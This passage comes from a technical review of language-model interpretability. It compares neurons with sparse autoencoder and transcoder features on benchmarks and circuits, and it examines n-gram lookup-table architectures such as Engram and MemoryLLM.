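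$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large or numerous feature activations. A larger λ produces fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

We can write down a perfect autoencoder for the two-neuron example by hand. It has three features, computed from the activations $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2), \quad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1), \quad f_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

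Exactly one feature is active for each of "social security", "civil war" and "high school". Multiplying the three features by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively, and adding the results gives back the original activations.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made the case for this approach in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Experiments with toy models had already shown that superposition can arise during training if the useful features are rare in the data. That rarity also makes superposition possible to undo, because when only a few features are active at once, usually only one combination of features is a plausible explanation for an activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, rather than building a model without superposition. They found over 4,000 features, including some active on DNA sequences,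 legal language or Hebrew text, and could find no single neuron corresponding to any of these.

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore replaces the layer with a wider one whose units are meant to be easier to interpret.

Both networks closely resemble the feed-forward layer. A learned feature has one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output, just as a neuron has a key and a value. If learned features turned out to be the right units, the key-value account could still be broadly correct, but the stored associations would belong to features instead of neurons.

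An autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activations imperfectly, though, so part of what the layer does remains unexplained. It can also split a simple concept over several features. For instance, a feature for words that begin with "s" may stay inactive on "short" because another feature already covers that word. Even a complete account of the features wouldn't explain what a given neuron was doing, so it wouldn't show whether neurons themselves store word sequences.

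### The same benchmark for both

Researchers had usually assessed learned features without testing the model's own neurons for comparison. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) scored both on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for autoencoders. They covered five models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2) and published their main results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

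They also tried keeping only the ten largest activations at each token and setting the others to zero, which makes neurons about as sparse as learned features. As a baseline, they scored the neurons of a randomly initialised model. The Gemma-2-2B results are below.

| Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output variance reproduced | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
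| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders offer only a small advantage over neurons, because the differences between methods are typically smaller than the variation between seeds and layers. Neurons also reproduce the layer's output exactly, since they are the layer's own units, and they split simple concepts less.

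The random model complicates this conclusion because it scored 0.798 in sparse probing. The trained neurons scored only 0.029 higher, and the autoencoder 0.048 higher. Random weights still turn each word into a consistent pattern of activations, and a probe can learn that the pattern for "excellent" usually means a positive review. Much of the sparse-probing score may come from such information about individual words, which is present even without training.

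A benchmark that barely separates a trained model from an untrained one can't give strong evidence that neurons are as good as learned features. A small gap between neurons and features could mean that both are good, or that the test is too easy to show a difference. The splitting score has the same problem, because the random model does nearly as well as the trained neurons and better than both learned alternatives.

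The automated descriptions of neurons score 0.031 above the random-model baseline, and those of autoencoder features score 0.103 above it. In Llama-3.1-8B the margins are 0.095 and 0.161. The gap between neurons and autoencoder features is about 0.07 in both models, which is small relative to the full scores but large relative to what training adds.

Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of this gap, with scores of 0.772 in Gemma and 0.807 in Llama. In the test, a language model predicts whether a unit is active, which is hard for a neuron with many weak activations, so some of the autoencoder's advantage probably comes from sparsity rather than better features. But those ten neurons reproduce only 16% of the variance in Gemma's layer output, so their descriptions leave out most of what the layer adds to the residual stream. The published comparison also doesn't include a random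 model restricted in the same way.

Autoencoders beat neurons by the widest ratio at removing misleading associations. This test measures how well altering 20 features separates two properties that occur together in the data, such as gender and profession. The autoencoder scored four times as high as the neurons in Gemma, and 0.219 against 0.048 in Llama. If information about gender is spread over hundreds of neurons, as superposition predicts, changing 20 of them would remove little of it. But Ye and colleagues warn that this score is very unstable, and all the methods are far from the maximum of 1.

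A further test is whether an intervention can change one property of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, without changing the others. The intended change succeeded in only about 1% of cases for neurons and 0.2% for the autoencoder. Other properties stayed the same in 95% of cases for neurons and 98.5% for the autoencoder, but an intervention that did nothing would score 100% on this measure.

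### What a person sees

One of the researchers also judged 200 units from the same Gemma layer without knowing where each came from. For each unit, the researcher read the ten texts that activated it most strongly and decided whether they shared a surface pattern (such as a particular word), a concept, or nothing clear.

| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | Nothing clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
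| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Only 28% of the neurons had a recognisable pattern, whereas the students who studied the WikiText-103 model found one for all 160 of their neurons. The standards were very different, since the students needed only three similar texts out of 25. Surprisingly, the autoencoder's features were no more likely than the neurons to have a recognisable pattern. Of the transcoder's features, 54% had clear patterns, and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance even with 50 units per method. Most of the additional patterns were surface patterns.

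The annotator also tried to guess where each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of the ordinary neurons but only 13% to 28% of the others, compared with 25% for random guessing. The annotator recognized the neurons by the size and variability of their activations, not by the content of the texts. Both results need repeating because there was only one annotator, who was also an author.

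Ye and colleagues then checked whether the transcoder's features matched Gemma's own neurons. For each of the 9,216 neurons, they looked for the transcoder feature with the most similar output vector. Only 5.7% of neurons had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and 41% had no match above 0.3. Of the 16,384 transcoder features, 66% resembled no neuron.

They suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons into simpler parts, or may have invented features that the layer doesn't use. Low similarity doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose a genuine feature is the sum of 12 neurons' value vectors, all of equal length and at right angles to each other. Its cosine similarity with each vector is $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, so superposition of this kind would cause a genuine feature to be counted as unmatched.

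The neurons with a close match were easier to understand. The annotator recognised a pattern in 23 of 50 matched neurons, but in only 9 of 50 unmatched ones. Some neurons may already be close to good features, while others make sense only in combination.

### Small circuits of neurons

Another way to compare neurons with learned features is to count how many of each it takes to explain a behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B.

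They searched for a circuit, a set of units that accounts for the behaviour, by ranking units on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural. They then fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and tested the model on 40 new pairs. If *m* is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, the faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\frac{m_{circuit} - m_{none}}{m_{full} - m_{none}}$$

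where $m_{none}$ is the difference when all the units are fixed. If the three differences are 3.8, 0 and 4 (for the circuit, no units and the full model), the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing only the units in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the same fraction should then fall to zero.

About 200 neurons, or a similar number of autoencoder features, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

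Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, which Arora and colleagues trace partly to how those studies defined a neuron. The studies used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. The study of illusions in BERT similarly used the coordinates of the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the non-linear function, which is applied to each hidden unit but not to the output coordinates.

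The rest of the gap disappeared when the researchers changed the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in this study and can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one pass, and treats the attention weights and other non-linear parts of the network as constants when calculating gradients. The result also held when the researchers ranked neurons without matched pairs of sentences, and the comparison in Gemma 2 further supported it.

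They also studied questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the step from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. These results, like the neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found in the same family of models, suggest that researchers can trace at least some behaviours without first training an autoencoder.

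A small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons. In the two-neuron example, the pair is enough to recognise "social security", but one of the neurons is also active on "high school". Finding the circuit shows which neurons matter in these sentences, but not what activates them in other text.

### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata made the strongest claim for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026 by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. He argues that most neurons have an understandable role and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata had previously worked on OpenAI's attempt to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL with GPT-4.

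His main example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and was for years a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it is also active on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative examples are important because a description broad enough to cover everything would not have predicted them.

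He proposes that neurons acquire several meanings through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then to related ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to the letters "pr" and also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, in which he found "pr" after decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali.

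The two theories make different predictions about which phrases share a neuron. If a model packs phrases together only because they never occur at the same time, phrases that share a neuron should be no more alike than phrases drawn at random. If neurons branch out, the phrases should be related in spelling, meaning or use. One could test this on the compound words in Pythia, whose early neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures to Gurnee and colleagues.

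In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata counts each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Counting the poles separately makes sense for a gated model, but a neuron with two unrelated meanings then counts as two single-function poles if the meanings have opposite signs.

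Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's 2023 project interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, while Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns that the 1.7% and 90% in his headline figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and use different standards. The 2023 figure depended on how well a short description predicted a neuron's activations. A neuron can have one main meaning, in a reader's judgement, and still be active on plenty of text that its description doesn't mention. Huang and colleagues found this problem when they audited the best GPT-2 XL descriptions.

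Liu and colleagues' count of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B may be compatible with Cammarata's figures, though it too appears to conflict with them. Their system would probably list "diy" and "do it yourself" as separate conditions and might not group them, while Cammarata counts such offshoots as part of one job.

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, which released the autoencoders that Ye and colleagues tested on Gemma. He called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that understanding part of what each neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may have important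 effects only in combination. "High school" is such a combination in the two-neuron example.

### From what activates a neuron to what it contributes

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that the neurons of gated models are sparse, can be described concisely, and behave predictably. Besides reading the texts that activate a neuron, they trace which earlier parts of the model caused each activation and group the activations by cause. Most of one neuron's activations are for "Colorado", but a small second group is for "tornado", presumably because the words look alike. They also compare neurons with random directions, a control whose absence weakened many earlier studies. They score each description on several tasks, including writing new text that should activate the neuron.

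*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds "John" in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by the examples that activate it, since the two topics are unrelated, but its output is the same word in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

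This resembles the GPT-2 neurons that represent the last word of many phrases, with different attention heads activating them in each phrase. Trigger examples may describe such neurons poorly because they show the input rather than the output. The texts look incoherent if what they share is the next word. The "John" neuron also represents the next word with negative activations, which a search for its highest activations would miss.

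Shone and Dunlap report that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is evidence against one kind of superposition. Neuron 1 in the two-neuron example should count as such a case, because it raises both "number" and "students" whenever it is active. If such neurons are rare, value vectors may mix unrelated concepts less than keys do. However, the result depends on reading vectors as words, which could miss contributions that don't correspond to any word.

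They also tested factual recall. Changing a single neuron rarely made the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. A fact could therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable from them, which would fit fact-editing results better than one dedicated neuron per fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Interpretability tools have also begun to include more data on neurons. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public site that until recently focused mainly on learned features, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

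## Models with a separate store for word sequences

Another way to test whether ordinary layers store word sequences is to build a model with an explicit table for them. If recalling phrases uses part of a normal model's capacity, the table should free that capacity, and the model should improve even on tasks that depend little on phrases. In January 2026, DeepSeek published such a design, called Engram. A month later, Apple researchers published MemoryLLM, in which feed-forward layers respond only to the current token.

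### How Engram looks up a phrase

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added Engram to two of a transformer's 30 layers. Engram works in five steps at each token position.

1. It merges equivalent tokens, so "Apple" and "apple" get the same number whether or not a space comes first. This shrinks the 128,000-token vocabulary by 23%.
2. It forms the bigram and the trigram that end at the current token. In "the train to New", these are "to new" and "train to new".
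3. It applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each n-gram into a row number. The merged vocabulary allows nearly ten billion bigrams, far more than the table has rows, so many n-grams share a row. Engram therefore uses eight tables for each length, each with its own formula. Two n-grams that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.
4. It fetches one row from each of the 16 tables and joins them into a single vector *e*.
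5. It uses the current residual stream *x* to decide how much of this vector to add.

Leaving out a small final step that mixes neighbouring positions, the last step is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(x)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad x^{new} = x + \alpha\, W_V e$$

Training sets the table rows and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, called the gate. The normalised vectors each have a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the number inside σ is about $\sqrt{d}$ times their cosine similarity. With *d* = 2,560, a similarity of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99 and −0.1 gives 0.01, so a slightly negative similarity to the context is enough to block a row.

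The row for "to new" could raise the score of "York", much as the "weather" neuron in OPT raises the score of "patterns". One token later, the row for "new york" could add information about the city. Engram looks up this row directly from the tokens, whereas an ordinary neuron depends on attention to combine information from the two words.

### The same size with and without a table

DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts. Each feed-forward layer consists of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The baseline has 72 experts per layer, of which six are active for each token, plus two that are always active. Cheng and colleagues cut the 72 experts to 55 to make room for a table with 5.7 billion parameters. The baseline and the model with the table each have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and were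 trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about named entities (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Classical Chinese poetry (CCPM) | 79.6 | 87.1 |

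The model with the table did better on every benchmark in the comparison. The largest gain was in poetry, where fixed wording matters, but reasoning and programming also improved more than factual recall did. We would expect this if the table frees capacity instead of just adding facts. But each model was trained only once, and some differences are small enough to be noise.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the split between experts and table in two smaller series of models, keeping the total size and the computation per token fixed. The best split gave experts 75% to 80% of the parameters that a given token leaves unused, and gave the table the rest. In the larger series, this split lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which reduced perplexity by about 1.4%. Models with only about 40% of these parameters in experts still matched those that had no table.

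So a lookup table can replace a good deal of feed-forward capacity, but this doesn't show what the removed experts would have done. The last 17 of 72 experts may add little, in which case many other uses of the same parameters might also have worked better.

### Less work for the early layers

An ordinary model can take several layers to recognise a name. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that turned a model's internal vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a written description at each layer. The first three descriptions were of a country, the next two were of a royal title, and only the sixth was of Diana.

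The Engram paper tested whether Engram shortens this process by applying vocabulary projection to the residual stream at every layer. In the early layers, the projected prediction was closer to the final one in the models with a table than in those without one. The paper also compared layers using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. At the last token of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline.

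A table of phrases should help most with named entities, so the gain of seven layers may not apply to other tokens. The projection result is also less direct evidence than it looks, because a table that writes likely next words straight into the residual stream would make early predictions look closer to the final output even if the layers above did the same computation as before.

In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best in layer 2, where it cut the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and it helped less in deeper layers. The table added parameters in this experiment, so some improvement was likely. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2, perhaps because the gate needs contextual information from one round of attention. The benefit of early placement fits the early token detectors in OPT and the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia's early layers.

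Attention seems to benefit too. In one test, models had to retrieve several items hidden in a 32,000-token text. An Engram model retrieved 97.0% of them, compared with 84.2% for a baseline with the same training loss. Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention has more capacity for distant text when it no longer has to combine neighbouring words.

### Switching the table off

When Cheng and colleagues set the table's output to zero in the trained model, scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their normal level, with TriviaQA falling the furthest. Reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of normal. The researchers conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

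The experiment shows that this model came to depend on its table, but not that facts have to be stored there. With the table off, the TriviaQA score falls to about 15 (29% of 50.7). The baseline, which never had a table, scores 48.8, so ordinary layers can hold nearly as many of these facts when trained without one. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the model was never trained with the table off, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The difference between tasks is also partly due to scoring, because TriviaQA requires a written answer, whereas a model can get some multiple-choice reading questions right by guessing.

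The gate shows more directly what the table responds to. It opens strongly at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way", and on Chinese idioms. However, the model computes eight gates at each token, and the researchers displayed the ones that best matched such patterns, so these examples have the same weakness as a neuron's top trigger examples.

### Does the benefit come from stored phrases?

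In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) adapted Engram to a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. At equal size, every version with a table produced worse images than the version without one. But switching off the table in a trained model ruined its images completely, which confirms that a model can depend heavily on a table that does not help it.

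They also trained a model with a table of fixed random numbers. Its images were almost as good as those of a model with a learned table (2.53 against 2.43 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better). Random rows store nothing about what follows a pattern, but they give each pattern a recognisable label that the rest of the network can learn to use. The result may not carry over to text, because images have nothing like idioms. A language model with a frozen random table would be a valuable control for Engram.

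A training-free method raises the same doubt for language. Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, average the existing word vectors of the last two or three tokens and add the result to the stream wherever the two point in similar directions. Across six Qwen3 and Llama models, this raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 0.98 to 1.72 points, but raised PopQA scores by at most 0.3.

This method can't supply stored continuations, because its average is the same for "New York" and "York New" and contains nothing that the word vectors didn't. Some of Engram's benefit could therefore come from giving later layers easier access to recent words. But the gains are modest, and the largest, 6.56 points on a set of difficult science questions, amounts to about 13 questions. Running the benchmarks with averages of unrelated words would show whether the local phrase matters.

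Other groups have had mixed results with learned tables. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, compared Engram with an experts-only baseline at two sizes. With 2.8 billion parameters, Engram raised the average score from 51.95 to 52.43. With 0.92 billion, it lowered the average from 45.62 to 45.03. The team suggests this may be because a small table forces more n-grams to share rows. But the whole loss comes from one yes-or-no benchmark, BoolQ, and without it Engram is ahead by about half a point.

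Sharing rows between n-grams may matter less than it seems. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a paper on compressing Engram tables, reports that giving the most frequent n-grams their own rows, in a variant called Engram-Nine, did not improve loss at equal size. The paper also cites a study of scientific reasoning in which this kind of memory helped on some inputs and hurt on others.

The method introduced in *Memory Grafting* is more informative about ordinary layers. It runs three million common n-grams through a larger language model and stores that model's internal vector at the last token of each. A smaller model uses these vectors as its table, with Engram as a fallback for other n-grams. This raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's average to 53.86. Vectors from fairly early layers of the larger model worked best, and those from deeper layers could make the loss worse. Ordinary layers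 therefore produce vectors for short phrases that another model can use, although the method may also pass on some of the larger model's general knowledge.

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a single-researcher report on two language models with similar tables, describes the clearest failure. The gates closed almost completely during training, with averages of at most 0.0031 in the larger model. Deleting that model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed the error on ordinary prose only in the sixth decimal place.

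Vollmer blames shared rows and the design of the first layers, which already combine each token with the three before it. If the second explanation is right, a table helps only where combining neighbouring words is hard for the rest of the model. GPT-2 and BERT have no such built-in step for combining neighbouring tokens. The gate also differs from DeepSeek's. It depends on the residual stream but never compares it with the fetched rows, so it is less able to reject a bad row while accepting a good one. Vollmer did not test these explanations separately.

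### Feed-forward layers without context

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, object that the input to an ordinary feed-forward layer is a mixture of everything earlier layers have added, so nobody can list the possible keys. They removed the problem by giving every feed-forward layer the original vector $x_0$ of the current token instead of the residual stream:

$$x^{next} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x) + \mathrm{FF}(x_0)$$

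A neuron in this model has the same activation on "York" whether it follows "New" or "Duke of". Feed-forward layers can't detect a phrase, so attention has to combine the words.

The neurons' only possible inputs are the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, so researchers can compute every neuron's activation on every token without searching a corpus for examples that trigger it. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by their activation patterns and found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. However, similar tokens usually have similar input vectors, so even random feed-forward weights might produce such clusters.

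The layer outputs can also be computed in advance and stored in a table. For the largest model, with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector, the full table has about 6.3 billion entries, roughly eight times the number of feed-forward weights it replaces. Jaiswal and colleagues propose keeping most of the table outside the graphics processor's memory and loading rows when needed.

Losing the context makes predictions worse. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after training on 50 billion tokens. "Active" parameters exclude the feed-forward weights that a lookup can replace.

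| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 25.5 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 30.0 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 27.3 |
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 32.2 |

MemoryLLM's perplexity is 18% higher than that of an ordinary model of the same total size, but it performs better than an ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters. Flex-MemoryLLM, a compromise between the two designs, moves three eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a layer that receives the residual stream. It performs nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same total size, so more than half of the feed-forward parameters can work without context with little loss in performance, at least in models of about a billion parameters.

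Jaiswal and colleagues also scaled down the feed-forward outputs and report that accuracy fell more on tasks based on recall than on tasks based on reasoning. Halving the outputs reduced accuracy by 70% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 1% to 11% on the reasoning tests. But accuracy on two of the reasoning tests could not fall much because it was already low at full strength. The model scored 52% on WinoGrande, where each question has two choices, and 62% on BoolQ, about what it would get by always answering "yes". LAMBADA is also a doubtful test of recall, since its answers depend on the earlier part of the passage.

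### From new models to GPT-2 and BERT

A model trained with a table can divide tasks among its components differently from a model trained without one. Engram's gains would make sense if ordinary feed-forward neurons store phrases one by one or in superposition, if attention handles much of the phrase processing, or if the baseline had failed to learn many of the phrases. MemoryLLM shows that attention can take over combining words when feed-forward layers can't do it, but GPT-2 was trained without that restriction.

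The designs also differ more from BERT than from GPT-2. Engram looks up n-grams that end at the current token. At a masked position, that token is only the mask symbol, and the lookup does not include the words to the right, which BERT can use.

Researchers could test this more directly by counting the token detectors and phrase communities in two copies of a small GPT-2-style model, one trained with a table and one without. If ordinary neurons store common phrases, the copy with the table should have fewer of both. If the counts were similar, the table would probably be helping in some other way.
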